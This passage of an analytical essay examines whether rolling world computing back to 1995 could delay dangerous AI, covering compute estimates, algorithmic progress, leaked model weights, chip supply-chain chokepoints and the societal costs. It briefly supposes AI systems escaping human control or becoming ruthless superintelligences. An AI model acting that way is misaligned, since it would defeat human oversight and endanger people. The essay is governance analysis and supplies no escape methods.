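The first row weakens the case for a 1995 level. If Byrnes's guess about the factor of 100 is right, the fastest computer of 1995, the Numerical Wind Tunnel, could have run a human-level AI at roughly human speed. Its 44.5 gigabytes of memory might also have been just enough. Byrnes first estimated that an adult brain stores 10 gigabytes or less, but later raised this to 100 after a reader reminded him of people like Kim Peek, who had reportedly memorised 9,000 books. A desktop would still have been at least a thousand times too slow.

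All these estimates are weak evidence. A reader commenting on *Thoughts on hardware compute requirements for AGI* objected that only a few of the brain's synapses are active at any moment, whereas graphics processors reach their advertised speeds only on dense blocks of arithmetic. A chip with the right number of FLOP/s might therefore be much less capable than the brain. Yudkowsky rejects comparisons with the brain altogether. Brains and computers use energy so differently that nobody would estimate the electricity an AI needs from the food a person eats, and he thinks we can't estimate the computation it needs from the brain either.

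Yudkowsky expects the requirement to end up far lower. In a written conversation published in 2022 with Richard Ngo, who then worked on AI governance at OpenAI, he said he would not be surprised if human researchers eventually got AGI to run on "a home computer from 1995", though getting close might take them a hundred years or a thousand. He was guessing what hardware would be enough, not proposing a limit. But if he is right, a rollback to 1995 would only buy time, even if governments removed every supercomputer. Byrnes knew of no written argument for the guess. He also doubts that the knowledge a human-level AI needs would fit in 16 megabytes, the most memory that a 1982 Intel processor could use. Thurrott's PC had half that much memory, although it also had a disk.

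Yudkowsky's guess comes from an older picture of the danger, which *Foom & Doom 1* calls a "brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, which Berglas also feared, a small team writes a program that improves itself and becomes a superintelligence within days, weeks or perhaps months, using very little compute. Today's AI companies have instead developed AI using enormous data centres, but their success does not rule out a method that needs less compute.

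*The Fatal AGI Hardware Gap*, a later post apparently by Cogliati, argues that a limit set at the wrong level could make matters worse. An AI that avoids harming others needs everything a ruthless AI needs, plus the ability to work out what would harm them, so it probably needs a bigger computer. If the limit fell between the two sizes, people could build only a ruthless AGI. A reader replied that an AGI built at random would almost never be ethical, so a higher limit would not help. The post's argument matters only if there is a reasonable chance of getting an ethical AI by accident.

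### How quickly better methods could close the gap

The Numerical Wind Tunnel could do about 5 × 10^18 FLOP in a year. That is enough to train a model with 200 million weights, using the common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens of training text per weight. This is within the size range of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019 with about 120 million to 1.5 billion weights.

Training GPT-4 takes 3.7 million times as much compute as the Numerical Wind Tunnel could supply in a year, but algorithmic progress compounds. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, then after about 14 years the Numerical Wind Tunnel could train a model as good as GPT-4 in one year. If they cut it to a sixth every year, this would take about 8 years of progress. A single Pentium is 1,700 times slower, which would add about seven years at the slower rate of progress, assuming that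 the model also shrank enough to fit in the Pentium's memory.

Researchers disagree about how fast algorithms have improved. Hernandez and Brown, at OpenAI, found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, fell 44-fold in seven years. For language models, Ho and colleagues estimated a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) could account for only a 3,360-fold gain over the same period, and found that most of it appears only in large training runs.

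The researchers first trained small language models with and without various improvements. Adding all the improvements together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so the gains overlap. The researchers then compared the transformer with the LSTM, a type of neural network widely used for language before 2017, at a range of sizes. The transformer's lead grew with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending the trend to the large training runs of 2023 gave a factor of 352.

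Another change that helps mainly in large training runs was a better balance between the number of weights and the amount of training text. Together with the transformer, it accounts for 88 per cent of the progress that the researchers could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. In training runs of 10^16 FLOP, by contrast, methods may have improved only about 20-fold since 2012, less than hardware did over a similar period.

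| Estimate | Gain per year | Years until the Numerical Wind Tunnel could match GPT-4 with a year of training |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, small training runs | 1.3 times | 56 |
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 1.7 times | 28 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, growing training runs | 2.1 times | 20 |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8 times | 15 |

The last column, calculated from the yearly rates, counts years from 2022, when OpenAI finished training GPT-4, so some of those years have already passed. The first row spreads the 20-fold gain evenly over eleven years. That row is probably the best guide to a world with computing held at its 1995 level, though it is slightly pessimistic, because a year's work on the fastest machine would be about 500 times larger than those small runs.

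The evidence for such a slow rate is limited. The largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained had 29 million weights, so their figures for 2023 are extrapolations. They did not test better training data, which they think could have contributed up to another factor of three. They also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. According to one estimate they cite, this technique improves a model as much as ten times the training compute would. However, it also requires more compute for every answer, and computers of 1995 would have little to spare.

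Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, reached similar results from separate experiments. In small language models of two sizes, methods that help at any scale together gave a gain of up to 3.5 times. Methods that need scale made the smaller models worse and made little difference to the larger ones. They classed the transformer and mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their weights for each token) as methods that need scale.

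The two papers draw different lessons for policy. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limiting compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress, because researchers couldn't tell which methods work well at large scale. Sanderson and colleagues warn that progress would continue and that governments also need to pay attention to research. They point to DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024 that performed about as well as Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model but was trained with a tenth of the processor hours, on less powerful chips. But DeepSeek still used 2.8 million processor hours, so the savings made by this well-equipped company are weak evidence of what anyone could do with the computers of 1995.

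The history of the transformer gives some support to both views. Sanderson and colleagues estimate that training the smaller of the two original transformers, which translated between languages, took 3.3 × 10^18 FLOP. The Numerical Wind Tunnel, the world's fastest computer in 1995, could have done that in about seven and a half months, so a rollback to 1995 would not have made the discovery impossible. But the researchers trained that model in twelve hours on eight graphics processors, which let them try many versions. They would have tried very few if each attempt had occupied the world's fastest computer for most of a year.

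Rates measured in the past may not predict a different kind of method. In his conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky granted that governments controlling all AI chips could keep an imaginary kind of AGI locked up through seven years of steady progress. Nobody would be tempted to make this AGI more powerful, and its dangers would be clearly marked. Even then, he worried about another change as large as the rise of deep learning. He did not think training huge networks on huge amounts of data was the most efficient way to turn computation into intelligence. Ngo thought neural networks had improved fairly continuously over decades and did not expect such a break.

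The human brain is some evidence that AI could be trained with much less compute. At Byrnes's upper bound of 10^14 FLOP/s, a brain would do about 6 × 10^22 FLOP in its first twenty years, or one three-hundredth of GPT-4's training compute. The Numerical Wind Tunnel would still need nearly 12,000 years to do that much computation, or about 120 years if Byrnes's factor of 100 also applies to learning.

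Because of this uncertainty, some people who want to cap compute also want to restrict research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would do both. It would leave training runs below 10^22 FLOP unmonitored. The fastest machine of 1995 would need about 1,900 years to do that much computation. If methods became two or three times as efficient every year, a 1995-level ceiling would delay dangerous AI roughly seven to eleven years longer than the treaty's threshold would.

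### Joining weak chips together

If a rollback limited only the power of each chip, a government could still connect many chips. Putting them in one building with fast cables would avoid the problem with modems. Training GPT-4 in a year would take about 6 billion 100 MHz Pentiums, more than a century of PC sales at the 1995 rate. At about ten watts each, the processors alone would use about 60 gigawatts, more than Germany's average electricity consumption.

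Engineers could do better than that with the same factories. An H100 has about 24,000 times as many transistors as a Pentium of 1995 but is ten million times as fast, so each transistor contributes about 400 times as much. A factor of about 18 comes from the H100's faster clock. The remaining factor of about 20 comes mostly from doing many simple, low-precision calculations at once, which engineers already know how to do and could apply to chips with 1995's transistors. If they gained the whole factor of 20, about 300 million chips could train GPT-4 in a year, and 5 million could train GPT-3.

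Five million chips is less than a tenth of the number of PCs sold in 1995. If methods improved a thousandfold, 300,000 such chips could train a model equal to GPT-4 in a year. Colossus opened with 100,000 chips, so Cogliati's thousandfold safety factor may not be enough.

### Models that already exist

Removing computers would not remove the weights of models that companies have already trained. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) gives Llama-2 7B as an example of a small model with significant intelligence. Meta made its 7 billion weights available for download in 2023. The weights take up 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, or 3.5 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte each, which makes the model slightly worse. Producing one token takes about 14 billion FLOP.

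A 1995 PC could run the model in principle. The compressed weights would fill seven 540-megabyte disks. Memory could hold only a tiny part of them at a time, so the PC would have to read all seven disks for every token. At 3 megabytes per second, a plausible disk speed for 1995, this would take about twenty minutes per token, and a 100-word answer would take nearly two days. A model with a billion weights would fit on one disk and give a less capable answer in about six hours. Neither model would be much use for outwitting people in real time.

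The Numerical Wind Tunnel, by contrast, could hold Llama-2 7B in memory without compression. At its Linpack speed, it would produce about twelve tokens per second, which is faster than most people read. Even a model with 70 billion weights would fit if compressed, and would run at about one token per second. The machine might be slower in practice, since it wasn't designed for such work. Some of the largest public models have around a trillion weights and would need about 500 gigabytes even when compressed, far more memory than the machine had. Mixture-of-experts models need fewer FLOP for each token, but the computer still has to store all their weights.

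People could also adapt the old models. Byrnes expects the weights of a trained AGI to end up on the dark web eventually, and points out that further training takes far less compute than training from scratch and may be just as dangerous. Training Llama-2 7B on another 10 million tokens would take the Numerical Wind Tunnel about a month.

None of today's small public models seems able to escape human control, so the surviving files would mostly give people a slow chatbot. The danger would be much greater if, before the rollback began, someone trained a superintelligence that could run in 40 gigabytes. Governments would then also have to get rid of every 1995-class supercomputer, because they could never be sure of finding every copy of a file that fits on a memory card.

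## How could the world's computers be taken back to an earlier level?

Governments would have to stop the supply of new chips and then remove the chips that people already have. Stopping the supply looks feasible for the most advanced chips, because only a few companies can make them, but it gets harder with every older generation. Dozens of companies can make chips like those of 1995, and manufacturers put them in cars, appliances and weapons as well as computers.

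### Stopping the machines that print chips

The supply chain is narrowest at the lithography machines, which print the circuits. In a chip factory, or fab, the machine shines light through a patterned plate onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. Other machines etch the pattern into the wafer or add material to it, and the fab repeats the process for dozens of layers. Light with a shorter wavelength prints finer circuits. Fabs made most 0.35-micron (350-nanometre) chips with 365-nanometre ultraviolet light, known as i-line. Later generations of chips needed deep ultraviolet light (DUV), at 248 and then 193 nanometres. The latest need extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres.

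An EUV machine produces its light by firing a laser at tiny drops of molten tin 50,000 times a second. Air and glass absorb this light, so it must travel through a vacuum and bounce off extremely smooth mirrors made by the German company Zeiss. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines (International Business Times, *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030*, 2026). ASML sold 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026 for $4.59 billion, or about $270 million each (Tom's Hardware, *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

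The Dutch government could therefore end the supply of new EUV machines by itself. Existing machines would keep working for a while, but they need spare parts and regular servicing from ASML, so withdrawing its engineers would probably stop them too. Acting early would leave fewer machines to deal with. DonanımHaber's *Çip devi ASML'nin gelirleri rekor kırıyor* (2026) reports that ASML delivered 44 machines in 2025, expects to make about 65 in 2026, and has plans that imply about 110 in 2028.

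Ending EUV would not take computing back even a decade. TSMC used DUV machines to make Nvidia's A100, the leading AI chip before the H100. SMIC, China's most advanced chipmaker, has used DUV to make chips of the same 7-nanometre generation by printing some layers in several passes, which is slower and ruins more chips. ASML sold 85 DUV machines in the third quarter of 2026, five times as many as EUV machines, and Nikon and Canon in Japan also make some types. A 193-nanometre DUV machine can print both 28-nanometre and 7-nanometre chips, so a government that wanted to allow only 28-nanometre chips would have to check how fabs used the machines.

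Tom's Hardware reports that in the same quarter ASML also sold 19 i-line machines, the type that printed the chips of 1995. Fabs still buy them because even advanced chips have some coarse layers.

### Closing the fabs and stopping sales

Krueger, who wants to dismantle the supply chain for AI chips, says that TSMC is really the only company making the most advanced ones. He thinks Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind and SMIC is further back. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) similarly finds that TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. But more than one factory is involved. TSMC is also investing in fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany, and *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) counts dozens of highly advanced fabs worldwide.

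Krueger also says that the main parts of the supply chain are all in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and Germany. This list omits South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung make high-bandwidth memory, the most expensive component of an AI chip. The only other major producer is Micron, an American company, so governments could halt AI chip production by cutting off the memory instead of the processors. The list also omits China's separate supply chain, which produces Huawei's Ascend chips. These accounted for about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI. If only the United States and its allies closed their fabs, China would be the sole supplier of AI chips.

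Krueger is wrong that most of the high-quality silicon in computer chips comes from the Spruce Pine district in North Carolina. The mines there produce very pure quartz, which manufacturers use to make the crucibles in which they melt silicon. The silicon itself comes from refineries in several countries. Hurricane Helene closed the mines for weeks in September 2024, but chip factories kept running on existing supplies. A long closure might do more damage, but closing the mines would be a poor way to halt chip production quickly.

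Closing a chip factory is technically simple. Barnett and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, rate the technology for a verified shutdown as fully ready, because satellites and electricity meters can show whether a factory is running. They rate control of equipment and materials one level lower, as needing significant effort. They propose a worldwide moratorium on producing AI chips and think it might delay dangerous AI by decades, possibly without limits on existing chips. Their plan depends on dangerous AI needing more compute than the world has yet built, so it becomes less useful as the world builds more chips.

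*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, suggests that monitors could let fabs that make both AI chips and phone processors stay open as long as they stopped making AI chips. This would work for a halt aimed at data centres but not for a return to 1995, because a new phone chip is thousands of times as fast as a Pentium. Converting an advanced fab to make 350-nanometre chips would waste most of its equipment, so governments would probably find it easier to close it and expand older fabs.

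A ban on sales would have to take effect as soon as governments announced it, or buyers would stock up. In July 1993, an explosion in Japan destroyed a factory that made 60 per cent of the world's supply of a resin used in packaging chips. Speculators rushed to buy memory chips, and the average price rose from $39 to $89 per megabyte in four weeks. Smugglers also get around bans on sales. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022, but Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI compute.

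### Branwen's argument about expensive factories

Gwern Branwen made the case for targeting fabs in *Slowing Moore's Law* (2012), an essay he has since updated. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Unlike Krueger, Branwen was considering how to delay whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, which some people thought would be dangerous. Emulation would need enormous computing power, but he thought other kinds of AI might need only a clever program, so slower chips would make it more likely that another kind of AI came first. He argued that governments could slow chip progress, but did not argue that this would be desirable.

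Branwen's argument relied on the rising cost of chip factories. A new one cost about $1.5 billion in 1998, $3 billion in 2007 and $5 billion in 2010. TSMC was planning one for $26 billion, about the inflation-adjusted cost of the Manhattan Project. As costs rose, companies dropped out. By 2012, 20 companies had made chips at 130 nanometres, but only five had reached 22 or 20. Branwen did not expect smaller factories to replace the large ones if governments intervened, because chipmakers depend on economies of scale and on the experience of making huge numbers of chips.

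Branwen also argued that production is fragile. In December 2010, the voltage at a Toshiba memory fab dropped for about 0.07 seconds. The fab took two days to return to full operation, and the interruption cut the world's output of flash memory for the quarter by 7.5 per cent. In October 2011, floods hit an area of Thailand that made a quarter of the world's hard drives. The storage company Backblaze, a large buyer, had been paying 4 cents per gigabyte and did not get that price again for two years. Branwen predicted that manufacturers would not catch up with the old price trend once the factories reopened, and prices then fell even more slowly than he had forecast.

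These cases show how quickly accidents can reduce supply, but they are weaker evidence that governments could keep it low. Mergers in the hard-drive industry, which Branwen discusses, may explain much of the slow recovery. Even a supplier with most of the market can sometimes be replaced. An industry analyst Branwen quotes says that chipmakers found plenty of alternatives to the Japanese resin within a week, although the memory shortage lasted until the end of 1995.

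Branwen thought that only governments could slow chip progress this way, because terrorists would find chip factories hard to damage and companies would rebuild them elsewhere. He also doubted that anyone could build a competitive factory in secret, since one uses up to 65 megawatts of electricity and needs special construction. But he thought China would probably refuse to join, and he was almost certain that no country would ever attack chip factories to delay AI.

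Since 2012, the number of companies at the leading edge has fallen from five to three, as he would have expected. Costs have risen more slowly than under the rule he cited, which says that the cost of a fab doubles every three years. That would have taken it from $5 billion in 2010 to $320 billion in 2028, but the updated essay puts TSMC's planned fab for 2028 at over $32 billion. He also quoted an analyst who thought advanced fabs would stop paying for themselves after 2014. Demand for AI chips has since made them extremely profitable.

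Two other changes affect his conclusion more. When he wrote, every leading fab was in the United States or an American ally. China can now make AI chips, though not the best ones. AI has also turned out to need huge amounts of hardware, so a halt in chip production would slow the kind of AI he expected it to help.

### Chips that many countries can make

| Process node | Introduced in about | Companies able to make it |
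|---|---|---|
| 350 nanometres | 1995 | Dozens |
| 130 nanometres | 2001 | 20 (in 2012) |
| 90 nanometres | 2004 | 14 (in 2012) |
| 45 nanometres | 2008 | 9 (in 2012) |
| 28 nanometres | 2011 | At least 8 |
| 2 to 3 nanometres | 2022 to 2025 | 3 |

*Slowing Moore's Law* gives the counts for 2012, and the others are rough. The three companies at the leading edge are TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States. GlobalFoundries, UMC, SMIC, Hua Hong and STMicroelectronics also make chips at about 28 nanometres. At least seven countries, counting Taiwan as one, have factories that make chips of that generation, and Japan, Germany and France are among them.

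At least fifteen countries can make 350-nanometre chips, including Austria, Israel, Malaysia, Russia and Belarus. *The Fab*, an online book, reports that Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore put the cost of the most advanced fabs in 1995 at over $2 billion. Their owners have long since recovered that cost, and companies can now equip a fab for 350-nanometre chips with second-hand machines. In 2024, Russia's government announced that the country had built its own lithography machine for 350 nanometres. A treaty that depended on ASML would not have prevented this.

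People can make even cruder chips without a factory. In 2021, Sam Zeloof, an American hobbyist, made a chip with 1,200 transistors in his parents' garage, using technology at about the level of Intel's in 1971. A Pentium had nearly three thousand times as many transistors, so Berglas was right that nobody can make fast chips in a garage. But no government could control every chip the way Krueger wants to control AI chips.

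A return to 1995 would permit 350-nanometre fabs, but governments would have to close or convert the much larger number of fabs built since then, including those that make ordinary parts for cars and machines. Infineon's AURIX chips, which many carmakers use to control engines and brakes, run at up to 300 MHz, three times the clock speed of a 100 MHz Pentium. If the limit applied to each chip, engineers would have to redesign these systems or governments would have to exempt them. The same problem would arise with weapons. The American commerce secretary said in 2022 that a single Javelin anti-tank system contained 250 chips.

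### Waiting for chips to wear out

If governments stopped production but collected no existing chips, the stock would shrink only as chips failed or their owners discarded them. The five largest designers of AI chips had shipped about 20 million by late 2025, according to Epoch AI. Some are much weaker than others, but Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that their total computing power equals that of over 15 million H100s.

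Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of it was less than a year old at the end of that year. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If sales kept growing at that rate, the stock would reach the equivalent of about 40 million H100s by the end of 2026.

If a halt left AI companies with no better chips to buy, they would keep the ones they had. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading chip and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, but this is a poor guide to how long chips would stay in use after a halt, because companies now switch when better chips appear, not when the old ones break. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* notes that AI chips generally last for several years, though the exact lifetime is disputed, and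 that many sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still in service.

Meta's experience gives a rough idea of how often AI chips break. While it trained its largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,384 H100 chips, problems with the chips or their memory interrupted the work about 200 times in 54 days. If each problem had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 8 per cent of its chips a year. The true rate was probably lower, since engineers can fix some faults by restarting or repairing the machine, though it might rise as chips age.

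| Chips lost each year | Time to halve the stock | Time to undo the growth of 2025 | Time to fall to thirty H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 per cent | 8 years | 13 years | 157 years |
| 20 per cent | 3 years | 5 years | 59 years |

The table starts from 15 million H100s and assumes that the same share of them fails every year. Its last column treats the combined computing power of all the personal computers of 1995 as equal to thirty H100s, which is a generous estimate. Even if a fifth of the chips failed every year, AI compute would take decades to fall to that level after production stopped. During that time, researchers could find methods that need fewer chips. A halt in production alone would therefore stop growth but not roll computing back.

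Ordinary devices are far more numerous. Microsoft has counted 1.4 billion devices running recent versions of Windows, and the telecoms company Ericsson estimates there are about 7 billion smartphone subscriptions. If the average phone can do 10^12 FLOP/s, all those phones have a combined peak speed equal to that of about 7 million H100s, or nearly half the AI chips of 2025. They would be almost useless for training a large model because they are scattered and have slow connections, but a limit on the world's total compute would have to cover them.

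People would also keep using their phones and computers for much longer if they couldn't replace them. They usually get rid of a phone after a few years because the battery weakens, the software stops receiving updates or they want a newer one, but the chips often still work. Collectors continue to run PCs from 1995.

### Buying the chips back

To lower the stock faster, governments would have to collect the chips and destroy them. They could begin with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which together held 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's figures also show that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. If the two governments agreed, they could reach most of it without entering people's homes.

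Krueger gives no total cost for compensating the companies and paying extra for missing chips, but sales figures allow a rough estimate. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing between February 2022 and October 2025 totals about $264 billion in Epoch AI's figures. Other designers shipped about 10 million chips, and Epoch AI's listed prices suggest an average of about $6,000 each, or $60 billion in total. All the chips together therefore originally cost about $320 billion.

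Companies would also want compensation for buildings, cooling and power equipment. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic and Amazon's data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, cost $35 billion and has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. That is $50,000 per H100 equivalent, so 15 million would cost $750 billion.

| What governments would buy | Assumption | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips sold by late 2025 | Original price | $320 billion |
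| The same chips with their data centres | $50,000 per H100 equivalent | $750 billion |
| Missing chips | 5 per cent of the stock, at $90,000 per H100 equivalent | $70 billion |
| EUV machines | 400 machines at $270 million | $110 billion |
| PCs and smartphones | 1.4 billion at $300 and 7 billion at $150 | $1.5 trillion |

The data centres, the missing chips and the EUV machines would together cost about $930 billion, less than 1 per cent of the world's yearly economic output. The price is rising quickly. If the stock reached 40 million H100s, the data centres alone could cost nearly $2 trillion, although newer chips provide more compute per dollar.

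Buying whole companies would cost much more. Nvidia alone reached a market value of $5 trillion in October 2025, mostly because investors expected it to keep selling AI chips. Governments could pay for factories and equipment but not for expected future profits. Shareholders would probably object, since those profits are most of what they paid for.

Offering a high price for missing chips could also encourage people to wait for a better offer, or to make new chips and sell them to the government. Governments could reduce these problems by paying only for chips made before a fixed date and lowering the price every month. People who wanted to use the chips for AI might still refuse to sell.

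Collecting ordinary computers would be harder than paying for them. In 2009, the American government spent nearly $3 billion buying about 680,000 old cars, and dealers had to destroy the engines. Owners took part because the money went towards a newer car. An owner who handed in a laptop under a 1995 limit would get a far worse computer, and the government would need to repeat the exchange billions of times. Barnett and colleagues give restricting consumer computers their lowest rating for technical readiness, meaning that no working prototype exists. Factories would also have to make the replacements before the old machines disappeared, but the remaining 350-nanometre fabs mostly make simple control and power chips.

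### Keeping the skills from returning

Once governments had destroyed the equipment, they would have to stop people from rebuilding it. Much of the knowledge needed to make advanced chips exists only in the experience of large teams. Krueger says that no single TSMC employee knows the whole process, and that this has helped the company resist Chinese industrial espionage. According to the page on the book's website, even a technologically advanced country would probably need more than a decade to reproduce the supply chain.

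Branwen found a similar pattern with nuclear weapons. Several countries have built simple bombs, but newcomers have not matched the most advanced American and Russian designs. Knowledge can also disappear when nobody uses it. In 1989, the United States stopped making Fogbank, a secret material used in some of its warheads. When it needed more about ten years later, many of the people who had made it were gone and the records were incomplete, so the government spent most of a decade learning to make it again.

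Countries that wanted faster chips would already know that such chips are possible, and they would have patents, textbooks, surviving machines and experienced engineers. Governments could pay those engineers to do other work. The book's website suggests this for AI researchers and points out that the United States did something similar for former Soviet weapons scientists in the 1990s. But the chip industry has many more people than AI research does. When Branwen wrote, TSMC employed more than 38,000 people and Intel more than 104,000, while the website estimates that only hundreds or a few thousand people have the skills to improve leading AI methods.

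The problem would be worst under a 1995 limit, because the permitted fabs would keep training new engineers. Intel and its competitors moved from 350 to 250 nanometres in about two years, and to 180 in another two. Their successors could repeat those steps with methods already in textbooks, and wouldn't need an EUV machine until much later.

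## What would people lose?

People who went back to the computers of 1995 would still know what they have learned since, so they could write much better software than anyone had at the time. In 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by examining up to 200 million positions a second on 480 specialised processors. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) cites a finding that a modern chess program could play at Kasparov's level on a single 100 MHz 486, an ordinary PC processor of 1994. But even with better software, some important uses of computers need far more calculation than any machine of 1995 could do.

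### Weather forecasting

A weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and calculates how heat, moisture and wind pass between them. Halving the length, width and height of the boxes takes about eight times as much calculation. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which has the world's leading model, cut the width of its boxes from 210 kilometres in 1979 to 9 in 2016. Forecasters also run a model many times from slightly different starting conditions to see how far the results diverge, which can multiply the work by 50 to 100.

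According to Thompson and colleagues, the average error in American three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017 (from 3.2°C to 1.7°C). A straight line between those two points gives an error of about 4.4°F for 1995. Their estimate of the effect of computing gives a similar figure, about 4.2°F. They found that the error fell by a third of a degree Fahrenheit with each tenfold increase in the weather service's computing power. If that power grew at its long-term average of 48 per cent a year, it rose nearly 6,000-fold between 1995 and 2017, enough to cut the error by 1.2°F.

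*What is next for National Meteorological Services?* (2020) reports that forecasts have gained about one day of range every ten years. At that rate, a three-day forecast in 1995 was about as good as a six-day forecast now, so people would lose about three days' warning of a storm if computing returned to its 1995 level.

Better computing may not be the only reason forecasts improved. In the American data, it accounts for 73 to 94 per cent of the variation in forecast error, but other things improved in the same years. *Progress and Prospects in Weather and Climate Modelling* (2020) also credits satellites and better ways of combining observations with the models, especially in the Southern Hemisphere, where the oceans leave few places for weather stations. Thompson and colleagues reply that weather services test the effect of computing directly, by letting a model run for longer than a real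 forecast would allow and checking whether the result improves. These tests show that computing helps, but not that it caused 73 to 94 per cent of the improvement. In chess, computing power accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in playing strength, yet a modern program can match Kasparov on a 486, which suggests that better software also contributed.

Forecasters would keep their better methods after a rollback, and perhaps the satellites, so 4.4°F is probably a little pessimistic. *Pushing the complexity barrier* (2012) found that forecast accuracy rises far more slowly than computing power. Accuracy also falls far more slowly when computing is cut, so the American weather service would lose more than 99.9 per cent of its computing power but just over one degree of accuracy. One estimate values weather forecasts at $31.5 billion a year to the American economy, and a rollback would destroy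 only part of that.

### Medicine, phones, electricity and science

Hospitals in 1995 already had CT scanners, which take X-rays from many angles and use a computer to turn them into a picture of a slice of the body. A typical scanner took about a second per slice. Today's best scanners record hundreds of slices in a third of a second, fast enough to show the arteries of a beating heart. With 1995 computers, doctors could still find a tumour or bleeding in the brain, but they would lose most of this heart imaging. They would also lose the newer methods that recalculate a picture many times to make it clear with a lower dose of X-rays.

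Drug research would slow but not stop. In December 1995, American regulators approved the first of the protease inhibitors, which transformed HIV treatment. But the first complete genome of a free-living organism also dates from that year, and it was a bacterium's, with 1.8 million letters of DNA compared with 3 billion in a human genome. Predicting the shape of a protein, which helps researchers find drugs that will bind to it, would suffer even more. Thompson and colleagues found computing figures for only five prediction methods, too few to measure the effect of computing reliably. The most demanding method used about 10^22 FLOP, which would take the Numerical Wind Tunnel, the fastest computer of 1995, about 2,300 years.

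People would lose video calls, banking apps and live navigation. They could still make calls and send text messages, as mobile phones could in 1995. Text messages are enough for simple mobile payments, since Kenya's M-Pesa service, which opened in 2007, lets people send money by text from basic phones.

Electricity grids worked in 1995, but their operators mostly managed large power stations. They now also balance millions of solar panels and wind turbines. A 1995 factory could have made a chip good enough for the electronics that connect a solar panel to the grid. But operators would have poorer forecasts of sun and wind, so they would need more spare capacity. Delivery companies already had barcodes and electronic orders in 1995, but without live tracking and computer-planned routes, they would need more stock and more lorries.

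Oil companies send sound waves into the ground and calculate the structure of the rock from the echoes. Thompson and colleagues report that about 70 per cent of wells succeed when companies use three-dimensional maps made this way, compared with 30 to 35 per cent otherwise. Companies have been able to make such maps since 1982, so they would still have them after a rollback, but it is hard to say how much worse the maps would be. At BP, each tenfold increase in computing was associated with a gain of 43 percentage points in the success of exploratory offshore wells, after allowing for a loss of 14 points a year as the easy oil ran out. BP increased its computing 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. At these rates, the gain over that period would be about 230 points and the loss about 290, so the rates cannot be a realistic guide to the effect of a rollback.

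Losing modern supercomputers could affect international security. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, and since then its weapons laboratories have relied on increasingly powerful supercomputers to check that ageing warheads would still work. If the laboratories had to give up those machines, they might ask to resume testing.

### Would people notice?

Berglas thought people would lose little, even if they went back to the desktops of 1990. He compared computers to cars, which have become safer and more comfortable since the 1950s but still do the same job at about the same speed.

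The comparison is fair for writing a letter or keeping accounts. It works less well for the Web, which also depends on servers. AltaVista, a search engine that opened in December 1995, ran on powerful servers and covered about 16 million pages. Today's Web is thousands of times larger. A 3-megabyte photograph would not fit in the 1 megabyte of memory Berglas would allow, and a typical 1995 modem would take 28 minutes to send it. The comparison also leaves out computers that people never see, such as those in scanners and weather centres.

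*Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, by Krueger, claims that consumers would lose little except AI if computing went back only a decade. This seems right for most consumers. In 2016 they already had smartphones with maps, video and mobile payments. Weather forecasts were nearly as good as they are now, and the European Centre was already using its 9-kilometre boxes. Some scientists would lose more, including those who predict protein shapes.

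The claim does not hold for a thirty-year reversal, because most of what consumers would miss appeared in the first twenty of those years. Wikipedia opened in 2001, YouTube and Google Maps in 2005, and Apple released the iPhone in 2007. Krueger himself says that his plan gets harder the further back it goes.

### Putting a price on it

Economists use growth accounting to estimate how much information technology has added to productivity. They measure growth in output per hour, then work out how much came from giving each worker more computers and software, and how much from greater efficiency in the industries that make them. Thompson and colleagues cite studies that attribute more than a third of all productivity growth since 1974 to information technology. Earlier studies attributed to it nearly all the late-1990s growth in total factor productivity, which is growth that extra labour and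 equipment don't explain.

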